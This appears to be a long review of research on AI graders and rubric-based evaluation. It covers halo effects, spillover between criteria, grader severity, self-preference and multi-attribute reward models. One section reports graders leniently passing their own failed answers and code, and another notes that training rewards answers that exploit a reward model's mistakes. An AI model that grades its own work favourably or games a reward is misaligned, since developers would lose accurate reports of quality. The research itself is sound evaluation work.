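Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four graders. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the graders can't meaningfully distinguish the criteria, but they don't specify whether they computed the correlations across individual answers or across models. Their conclusion would follow if they used individual answers. If they used each model's average score over all the prompts, high correlations would be much less surprising, because better models may be better at everything. The 11 models in this part of the study included both OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would lose on almost any criterion, and a later version of GPT-4.

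The formula for a rank correlation shows how easily 11 such models could reach 0.93:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose the correctness and style rankings of 11 models are identical except that five pairs of neighbours swap places. Ten models then differ by one rank each, so the squared rank differences sum to 10 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 60/1,320, or 0.95. The two criteria would look almost interchangeable even though they rank five of the ten neighbouring pairs in opposite orders.

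The correlations probably do run across models. Some of the paper's other measures treat each prompt like a question in an exam, which makes the models the candidates. The results of the prediction test point the same way. If a grader gave an answer nearly the same score on all five criteria, one would expect its overall verdict to match them, but the verdicts often didn't. The table gives the share of variation in the verdicts that the criterion scores failed to explain, this time across individual judgements:

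| Grader | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The team fitted two formulas to predict the verdict from the five scores. One was a weighted sum of the scores, and the other also included their squares and products. The table gives the figures from whichever formula fitted better.

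Feuer and colleagues read the unexplained share as a failure to follow the rubric. Some of it may instead come from graders following the rubric, which told them to adjust the weights to the request, because a single formula can't capture those adjustments. But the weights matter only when an answer's criterion scores differ. An answer with a 4 on every criterion averages 4 under any weights, so if a grader's scores are nearly identical within each answer, changing weights can't explain its verdicts.

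Unreadable replies are another possible cause. When the team's program couldn't extract a score, it recorded a tie. This happened to 0.06% of GPT-4o mini's scores, but to 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the set-up. A tie recorded for the verdict but not for the criteria, or the reverse, weakens the measured link between them. The highest figures in the table are therefore poor evidence of how the grader weighed the criteria, while the 26.2% for GPT-4o mini is more reliable.

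After the team converted the judgements into leaderboard scores, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the graders' inconsistency behind a stable ranking. They are right, but averaging over hundreds of prompts is also a legitimate way to remove noise. If the team fitted one data point per model, the flexible formula could also have matched any leaderboard perfectly, because it has 21 adjustable numbers and no set had more than 12 models.

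### Rebuilding the overall score

Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, predicted overall scores from dimension scores much more accurately. They had four models grade summaries, dialogues and essays from four datasets, using three prompts. The dimension scores explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variation in the overall scores.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these ranges. Feuer and colleagues' most consistent grader, GPT-4o mini, had 26.2% unexplained, just outside Bhat and Varma's range. Feuer and colleagues also set a different task, asking graders to compare responses and reconsider the weights each time. Such details seem to matter a lot. In Bhat and Varma's experiments, the structure of the rubric explained 38.4% of the variation in how graders combined the dimensions, while the choice of model explained 2.2%. But on Arena-Hard Auto, graders using the same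 rubric still differed greatly. The choice of model may matter little among competent graders but a lot when a grader often fails to produce a readable score.

Even with a good fit, a grader may combine the dimensions differently from people. Bhat and Varma also compared how AI graders and people ordered the traits, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders. The values ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Part of this mismatch may arise because separate weights are hard to estimate for traits that rise and fall together, a problem that affects people's orderings too.

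Bhat and Varma then damaged particular traits in the texts and found that a grader's overall score can fit a formula closely without responding to the damage as it should. A developer who sees a low correctness score next to a low overall score therefore can't assume that the first caused the second, since both may come from a general impression. On Arena-Hard Auto, the dimension scores were a poor guide to the verdict simply because the verdict often departed from them.

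### Damage to one dimension

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and detailed damage test. The researchers had GPT-4 damage 1,000 short texts, such as summaries of news articles and dialogues, in 18 ways each. The changes included adding spelling mistakes, reordering sentences and contradicting the source. Human annotators then judged which criteria each change should affect, using a sample of the texts. When they had detailed definitions, their judgements matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

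GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts. The table shows how far its average score fell on five of the 11 criteria:

| Damage | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Simplicity | Agreement with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

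Spelling mistakes should lower a summary's fluency score, which covers grammar, but not its score for agreeing with the source. False facts lowered unrelated scores more than spelling mistakes did. In one summary, a man learns that Samsung makes a cheaper tablet than Apple. In the altered version, he is told to avoid Samsung at all costs. The English is still good, but changes of this kind lowered grammar scores almost as much as accuracy scores. Reordering the sentences was meant to lower the coherence score but barely did.

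GPT-4 detected the intended damage more often than GPT-3.5, but the damage also affected its scores on unrelated criteria more. Hu and colleagues told the graders to use only the stated criterion, which helped slightly and inconsistently. Some of the effect remained even when they left the criterion blank, which suggests that the models consider grammar and contradictions by default when judging text.

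These graders are old, but spillover also appears in later models. *ReportLogic* (2026) damaged one aspect of the reasoning in long research reports and measured how often graders confined the penalty to that aspect. Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 both let the penalty spread substantially to other aspects. A grader trained for this task was among the best at confining it, so the problem is at least partly due to training. *ReportLogic* also found that resisting an attack and locating the damage were separate skills.

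A grader can also avoid spillover by hardly responding to anything. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven graders with small edits that changed either what a text claimed or only its style. Human annotators decided which way the verdict should move. When the graders were set to be similarly steady under style changes, they scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responding to changes in meaning. They usually detected when a claim became broader but largely missed when it became firmer.

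A grader that doesn't account for how firmly a claim is stated might give the same honesty score to "this will not interfere with warfarin" and "this probably won't interfere, but check with your pharmacist".

### AI graders and trained essay markers

Human raters show halo too, so AI graders might still be the better choice if they show less. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared the two in a pre-registered audit of essay marking. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, giving up to 200 points for each of five skills. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already marked.

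To separate halo from real connections between the skills, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the skill:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds of a score at level k rather than the level below. θ is the essay's quality, α the grader's severity, δ the difficulty of the skill and τₖ the difficulty of reaching level k. The small term ρ allows for differences between repeated gradings. The model predicts a score for every skill, and halo appears as a correlation between the errors for different skills. For example, an essay that gets a higher grammar score than predicted also tends to get a higher argument score than predicted from the same grader. Sunkavalli averaged this correlation over all pairs of skills.

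In the planned comparison, the AI graders' halo averaged 0.264. Human graders' halo was 0.00 to 0.07 in one set of English essays and 0.26 in another, for a pooled baseline of 0.148. The AI average was 0.116 above that baseline, slightly more than the planned margin of 0.10. But the AI graders scored Portuguese essays, while the human graders scored English essays on different skills.

Sunkavalli then had the AI graders score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and put everyone into one calculation for each set. The result reversed:

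| English essays | AI graders: median halo | AI graders: range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli calls it unresolved whether AI graders show less halo than people. The second comparison was not part of the original plan, and the halo measure depends heavily on who else is included in the calculation. When that changed, the human raters' halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, even though their marks were the same.

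The second comparison may be biased against people. Because the calculation includes 11 AI graders and only two people, the AI graders largely determine each essay's estimated quality. A person who likes an essay more than the AI graders do will score it above the prediction on every trait, which counts as halo even if the person judged each trait carefully. The safest conclusion is that both kinds of rater show some halo and that neither clearly shows less.

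### Severity and new versions

The audit's clearest result is that AI graders differ in severity. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient AI graders differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for the two trained people.

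Correlation can't reveal such a gap, because subtracting 189 points from every essay's score leaves the order unchanged. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human ENEM scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. A developer who chose a grader by correlation could pick a very harsh or very lenient one without knowing it.

A new version of a model can also change its severity. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same ENEM essays:

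| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance. Sonnet shifted in opposite directions in successive updates, so a developer can't predict the next change from the last one.

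An equal shift in two answers' scores doesn't affect the choice between them, but it matters when scores are compared with a fixed limit. A fall of 133 points out of 1,000 corresponds to about half a point on a 0 to 4 scale. After a similar update, a rule that rejects answers with a safety score below 2 would reject some that it had previously accepted.

When Sunkavalli asked AI graders for a single score out of 1,000 instead of five scores for separate skills, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. A project that switches between one overall score and several therefore can't treat the old and new totals as comparable.

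Comparing a grader with people on a small sample helps correct its scores. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate and remove each grader's average offset, which reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one severe grader wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction and 10% after it, but the share that wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. A fixed correction can't remove a grader's disagreements with people about particular essays, and on some of the English sets the graders' severity also varied with the quality of the writing.

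Developers can detect most version changes by rescoring the same essays after each update. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The smallest shift, between the two versions of Opus, required about 100 essays.

### One call or several

A developer can ask an AI grader for all the scores in one call or make a separate call for each dimension. The worry about a single call is that each score depends partly on the ones the model has already written.

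In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four criteria in one reply. Its scores for coherence and for factual agreement with the source had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. This gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the experts rated most summaries near the top for factual agreement, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. But with a correlation of 0.979, GPT-4's second score adds almost no information to the first.

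Stureborg and colleagues also varied where coherence came in the list. GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts on coherence, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. Agreement was only slightly lower when coherence came later, so dependence between scores doesn't necessarily make each one much less accurate.

Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score 125 ENEM essays again, with a separate call for each of the five skills. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. This was an exploratory test on a small sample, and it measured halo rather than accuracy. Separate calls also have separate random errors, which can lower the correlation between the skill scores even if the grader distinguishes the skills no better than before.

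An AI grader's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared grading criteria together with grading them separately on the same responses. On medical conversations, where each criterion is either met or not, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria. On scientific answers, scored from 0 to 4, it did so for only 72.0%. Repeating a grading with a different random seed left at least 98% of verdicts unchanged, so chance can't explain the difference. Reordering the list alone reversed some verdicts.

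The study emphasises that all the verdicts on a medical conversation matched in only 36% of cases. That figure is low mostly because each conversation is judged on many criteria. If the verdicts on ten criteria each had an independent 88.7% chance of matching, all ten would match only 30% of the time.

These comparisons show that the two modes disagree, but not which one is right. The researchers treated the separate verdicts as the standard and trained the graders to reproduce them in a joint call. For the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, this raised agreement on the scientific answers from 77.4% to 91.4%. A developer could therefore get much of the effect of separate calls from a single call, provided the separate verdicts are a good standard.

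Scoring each dimension in a separate call doesn't guarantee separate judgements, because a grader asked to score only correctness still sees the answer's tone and layout. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) looked at texts whose true score on one dimension differs greatly from their scores on the others, such as a well-written summary that leaves out the main point. If other dimensions influence the grader, it should be especially inaccurate on these texts. The study found this pattern in most settings, even though such graders generally score one dimension at a time.

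Scoring the dimensions separately rather than together seems to make little difference when ranking whole models. Feuer and colleagues had graders score correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls. The models' scores changed dramatically, but their order barely did. The researchers conclude that joint scoring did not cause the problems they had found. However, their models differed so much in ability that almost any reasonable method would have put them in a similar order. In training, a grader often compares two answers from the same model. These differ much less, so modest spillover from one dimension's score into another's could decide the winner.

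Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive AI graders judge 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine datasets, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call for the whole rubric. They compared both sets of judgments with human labels. They mainly wanted to know whether cheaper models that return only probabilities could replace these graders, and they reached the same conclusions with both methods. This is indirect evidence that joint calls are not much less accurate on average, though an average can hide errors on unusual texts, such as the well-written summary with no main point. Separate calls cost more, but the bill rose far more slowly than the number of requests.

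A joint call is therefore a reasonable default for leaderboards and for combined scores in which small errors cancel out. A separate call is most justified when one dimension acts as a limit, because a pleasant tone could raise a dangerous answer's safety score above the threshold. A developer can check whether the extra call is worthwhile by running the damage test with joint and separate calls.

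## How accurate and stable AI graders' scores are on each dimension

An AI grader without the information that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin might wrongly give Answer A a 4 for correctness every time. Other graders without that information would give the same score. So neither consistent scores nor agreement with other graders shows that a grader is accurate. To show that, its scores have to match those of people who judged the answer well.

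AI graders usually agree with themselves more than with people. When Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, judge 82 text-criterion pairs twice, it gave the same verdict on 71 of them. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, had five older models score 50 items from HelpSteer2, once with example ratings in the prompt and once without. Each model's two sets of scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.88, but the scores given without examples correlated with human scores at only 0.31 to 0.65.

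Agreement among graders can also be a misleading sign of accuracy. The five models agreed with one another about equally well on helpfulness and verbosity, with intraclass correlations of 0.68 to 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). But their scores correlated more strongly with human ratings for verbosity (0.39 on average) than for helpfulness (0.20).

### Graders compared with human labels

In the largest recent comparison by dimension, Rao and Callison-Burch tested three inexpensive language models and two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only probabilities. They used 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine datasets, which come from seven benchmarks with human labels. The datasets include chemistry answers, medical conversations, essays by English learners and HelpSteer2 responses.

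The decision models did well in this contest. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. On HelpSteer2, however, matching a language model is a low bar. The table shows results for four attributes of 90 responses, along with a guess that ignores the response and always gives the most common level for each attribute:

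| Grader | Exact match with the human label | Average weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 60.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.2% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.8% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.6% | 0.34 |
| Jev | 48.6% | 0.29 |
| Decider | 63.1% | 0.47 |

Only the Decider beat the constant guess, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the judgements that only one of the two got right, the Decider got 45 and the constant guess got 36. The Decider's training data also included HelpSteer2's attribute labels, so it had already learned how these annotators rate.

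### Why a constant guess scores so well

A grader can raise its exact accuracy by favoring the most common score. Suppose people rate ten responses for coherence and give six of them a 4, two a 3, one a 2 and one a 1. A grader that always answers 4 is exactly right 60% of the time. A harsh grader that scores every response one level too low is never exactly right, even though it puts all ten in the correct order.

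Weighted kappa reverses this result. The constant grader's average squared disagreement with people is 1.5. Shuffling its scores among the responses changes nothing, so the disagreement expected by chance is also 1.5, and kappa is 0. The harsh grader's average squared disagreement is 1, while chance would give 3.02, so its kappa is 1 − 1/3.02, or 0.67. The harsh grader is therefore better for choosing between two answers.

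The three language models also scored HelpSteer2 responses 0.26 to 0.48 levels too low on average, which explains part of their poor exact accuracy. But their kappas were low too, so they disagreed with the annotators about more than severity. Across the three language models and Jev, the average kappa was 0.66 between two graders and 0.31 between a grader and the labels. The graders agreed more with one another than with people on all seven datasets that mainly use graded scales.

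### Unstated conventions and weak labels

One possible reason is that human raters follow conventions that nobody wrote down for the AI graders. Rao and Callison-Burch's best example is a set of essays by English learners, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 5. The language models matched the raters' scores only 14.1% to 29.8% of the time, and nearly all their wrong scores were too low. When the researchers raised every model score by one level, the match rate rose to between 46.8% and 59.6%. Two trained raters matched each other 51.4% of the time.

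The raters had learned to score essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The AI graders had only descriptions such as "Some errors in grammar and usage" and a note that level 5 meant native-like ability, so they may have compared the essays with a native speaker's writing.

AI graders scored how engaging replies were in two sets of dialogues, using the same three-level description for both. In the first set, people gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings, and the graders' scores were 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on average. In the second, people gave the top level in 34.7% of their ratings, and the graders' scores were at most 0.31 levels too low. People may have judged each reply against the others in its set, which the graders never saw.

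The graders sometimes seem to have been right when they disagreed with the labels. One answer in the data says that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three crowdworkers rated the answer entirely accurate, but the graders marked it down, and Gemini identified the false claim. HelpSteer2's correctness labels may have a similar weakness, since they follow the helpfulness ratings so closely.

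Rao and Callison-Burch inferred these explanations from the errors and did not test them by changing the instructions. However, with the same descriptions and no disclosed training on the learners' essays, the Decider matched the labels up to 51.0% of the time, almost as often as a trained rater, so a missing convention doesn't always prevent a grader from matching people.

### Graders that repeat one another's mistakes

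AI graders can make the same mistakes, which makes it harder for a developer to use one to catch another's. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the three language models on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected from their usual answers on similar items. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors.

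Some of these errors are open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. But the graders also shared errors on items where the human raters all agreed.

The researchers then calculated the effect of having a decision model answer the easy cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. This often cut costs by more than half. When the language model was one of the inexpensive ones, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with the threshold chosen using the correct answers. Majority votes were not reliably more accurate than the best grader either. Agreement from a second grader is therefore less reassuring than it seems, especially when the first is very confident.

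### Which dimensions are hardest

Siro and colleagues' HelpSteer2 results differ a lot by dimension. The table shows the correlation between human scores and those of the five models, without example ratings in the prompt:

| Dimension | Average of the five models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.38 |
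| Helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.00 | −0.14 to 0.13 |

These averages are mostly lower than the correlations of 0.31 to 0.65 that the same models got on HelpSteer2 as a whole. The overall figures probably pool scores across dimensions. A grader could then get a good correlation without distinguishing between responses, just by giving them all high scores for coherence and low ones for complexity.

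With only 50 items, each model's correlation is uncertain by almost 0.3 in either direction. The coherence result is weak evidence because HelpSteer2's coherence ratings vary so little. The gap between verbosity and correctness is more convincing because Rao and Callison-Burch found it with newer models. In their test, the language models and Jev had kappas of 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity but only 0.16 to 0.30 for correctness. A grader can tell how long and detailed a response is from the text alone, but judging correctness requires facts that may not be there.

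The two studies differ on complexity, where Rao and Callison-Burch's kappas were no higher than 0.33. Jev and the language models never used the top two of the five levels, although people put 10 of the 90 responses in the second-highest. This mismatch lowers kappa, but a correlation can still be high if the responses are ranked in roughly the right order.

Siro and colleagues conclude that AI graders are least reliable on factual and specialist tasks. On summaries of biomedical papers, the models' overall correlations with human scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 on everyday dialogue. But on these summaries, the models' scores for readability and repetition also barely correlated with human scores, even though judging those qualities takes much less biomedical knowledge. On news summaries, the correlations for agreement with the source were 0.27 to 0.38, about the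 same as for fluency. Difficulty with facts therefore explains only part of the low correlations, and the biomedical results may also reflect unreliable human ratings.

### Safety, honesty and tone

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, covers parts of safety, honesty and tone, which HelpSteer2's attributes leave out. Its criteria cover topics such as referring emergencies, expressing uncertainty and communicating suitably. Rao and Callison-Burch compared graders with physicians on 406 verdicts:

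| Grader | Accuracy | Unmet criteria wrongly accepted | Met criteria wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 17.0% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Jev | 77.1% | 31.4% | 15.6% |
| Decider | 75.4% | 38.8% | 12.4% |

Luna had the lowest accuracy but also marked the fewest unmet criteria as met. If the criterion is that a reply must send someone with chest pain to hospital, wrongly accepting a reply is far more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. If the error rates for this criterion matched the averages, choosing the Decider over Luna for its higher accuracy would more than double the rate of dangerous mistakes.

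Physicians don't always agree on these criteria. On 50 items that at least three physicians had judged, one physician matched the majority of the others 87.3% of the time. No grader's result differed significantly from that figure, but with so few items the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

There is less evidence on honesty. The closest criteria cover hedging, or expressing suitable uncertainty, and account for 108 of the 406 verdicts. But the accuracy figures above combine them with criteria on other topics, so a grader could be accurate overall and still miss the false confidence in Answer A.

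### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

A developer can also change how the grader uses the rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- Single rubric: the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- List of items: the grader makes a separate yes-or-no call for each required item, and a program adds up the results.
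- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. The team chose the weights using 85 artificial examples.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the error on artificial examples.

The team tested these methods with four OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old. The four tasks were scoring school essays, judging whether a model had carried out a harmful request, marking biology answers, and rating AI agents' attempts to order DNA. The table averages the five models' errors, as a percentage of the scoring scale. A dash means that the team didn't use the method on that task:

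| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| Prompt optimisation | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three tasks. On the biology answers, the list of items did better, mainly because it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error was slightly lower with the single rubric (12.0%) than with the list (14.4%). Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying a list with smaller models or long checklists.

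Some of the elaborate prompts may have stopped the graders from distinguishing between answers. After prompt optimisation, four of the five models had the same 18.8% error on the DNA orders, probably because they gave nearly every attempt the same score.

The study is good evidence against complicating a prompt without checking the result. It is weaker evidence against rating dimensions separately, because it measured only the error in the final score. Criteria decomposition may have failed because the artificial examples produced poor weights, even if the scores on the separate criteria were accurate.

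The harmful-request task adds some evidence on safety. Three people judged whether each response carried out the request, and the score was the number who said yes. With a single rubric, GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scale, so it was fairly good at recognising when a response complied with a harmful request. But like RewardBench's safety questions, this task doesn't test for dangerous errors in answers to innocent questions.

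Dev and colleagues also had small groups of non-experts use the same rubrics. GPT-4.1 was significantly more accurate than three administrative assistants on the essays. On the biology answers, its error was lower than that of three research assistants, but the difference was not statistically significant in the strictest analysis.

### Self-preference under yes-or-no rubrics

A grader may be accurate on average but too lenient with answers it wrote itself. Yes-or-no criteria might seem to prevent this, because they leave less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the idea with 12 models that both wrote and graded answers. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated:

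self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a grader passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A grader that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. If it passed both at the same rate, the ratio would be 1.

The researchers first used criteria that a program could check. For each grader, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed other models' failures. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as using no commas, 11 of the 12 graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On a benchmark that asked whether code would pass particular tests, most graders clearly favored their own work. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15, although 97% of its verdicts on the code were correct. A ratio that high can come from a small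 number of errors. For example, a grader that passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have a ratio of 20.

When a model approves its own faulty code, the cause may be a misunderstanding of the programming problem more than favoritism. The misunderstanding that led to the faulty code may also lead the model to approve it. Training a model on its own verdicts is equally harmful either way, because it would reward mistakes the model can't detect.

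For HealthBench, the researchers had no program to determine the correct grades, so they used the majority vote of five AI graders, which can also be wrong, particularly if the graders share mistakes. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. It was stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, so scores for tone and one important part of safety were especially prone to this bias. It was also stronger on criteria that deduct points for faults. GPT-5 favored its own answers, with a self-preference ratio of 1.54, but Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own, with a ratio of 0.71.

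On the benchmark of simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among graders from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and didn't lower accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch found no reliable gain from votes over the best single grader, so votes may be more useful for fairness between models than for accuracy. Self-preference was much stronger when graders chose between two answers than when they used a rubric. It was slightly stronger when they judged one criterion at a time than when they judged all of them together, which is a small reason not to grade each criterion in a separate call.

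### Why internal consistency is not accuracy

Comparing a grader with people or a program requires correct answers, which are expensive to collect. Some researchers therefore borrow a measure from psychological testing called internal consistency, which needs only the grader's own scores. It shows how strongly the items on a test rise and fall together. For a checklist of K items with an average correlation of r between them, a standard version is:

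internal consistency = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.098, the internal consistency is 0.52. If a grader gave each response the same score on all ten items, based on one general impression, the average correlation and the internal consistency would both be 1. That would be an extreme case of the inflation that Humphry and Heldsinger point out in essay marking.

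*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that even a grader without this fault can get a misleading figure. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave complete verdicts on 180 of them. The internal consistency of its verdicts was 0.5223, using a formula closely related to the one above. The correct verdicts gave 0.5231, so a perfect grader would have scored almost the same, and 0.52 is misleading as a measure of the grader.

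The close match is partly luck. Scattering errors at random, at Claude's error rates, lowered the figure to 0.470 on average. Claude's real errors were concentrated in certain questions and answers, which raised it again. The choice of answers matters much more. In simulations with the same 4.72% error rate, internal consistency ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

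Zhu recommends reporting how often a grader wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each item, and Rao and Callison-Burch's table of HealthBench errors is closer to this. In Zhu's own test, Claude accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. With a pass mark of six claims out of ten, 10% of its pass-or-fail decisions were wrong, although fewer than 5% of its verdicts on individual claims were. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a good first step.

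## Whether separate scores train better assistants

A reward model that ranks ready-made answers accurately may still train a poor assistant, because training favours whatever answers earn the most reward, including those that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Much of the evidence on separate scores doesn't involve training an assistant. For example, on a benchmark of ready-made answers, the reward model trained only on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings slightly outscored the one trained on all five attributes. Experiments that do train an assistant often change the data, the grader or the computing power as well as the form of the score.

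### Several rewards in 2023 and 2024

SteerLM kept attribute ratings separate by adding them to the assistant's input, while *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) keeps them separate in the reward. People find it hard to compare two long answers that each have a mixture of faults, and one score for several paragraphs gives the training algorithm little information about which sentence to change. The researchers therefore had annotators mark faults in particular passages, then trained three reward models on these marks: one for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, one for factual errors and one for missing information. The first two score an answer piece by piece, the third scores it as a whole, and the reward is a weighted sum of their scores.

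The resulting assistant made fewer of these errors than one trained on overall preferences, and changing the weights changed how it answered. But it also received rewards more often during training. In a separate experiment on toxic language, a single toxicity score worked better when the algorithm received it after every sentence instead of once at the end, so some of the benefit probably came from more frequent rewards.

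*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a reward model called ArmoRM. The researchers froze a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and trained one extra layer to predict ratings for attributes such as honesty, verbosity and safety. A small network then weights each rating according to the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the underlying Bradley–Terry model.

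The small network learned the weights from pairwise choices, so they come from overall preferences, as in HelpSteer2's formula. ArmoRM also used more training data than the model it was built on. The result shows that attribute ratings can be part of a strong reward model, but it doesn't show that they train a better assistant.

### Yes-or-no principles from written feedback

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, let annotators' own comments supply the dimensions. The name stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. The NVIDIA team started with 40,821 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer3 project. Each response had up to three written comments, which the team turned into training data in four steps:

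1. The language model DeepSeek-V3 read each comment and listed the principles behind it, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". For each principle, it quoted the supporting passage and recorded whether the response satisfied the principle fully, partly or not at all.
2. A program discarded the 2.2% of principles whose quotation did not match the comment. The team also dropped "helpfulness", which it regarded as an overall judgement, and the 13.8% of verdicts that said "partly".
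3. A principle survived only if every other annotator of the same response had raised a similar one. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after the team merged those with the same meaning.
4. The reward model learned to read a prompt, a response and one principle, and to answer Yes or No.

The reward is then:

reward = ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

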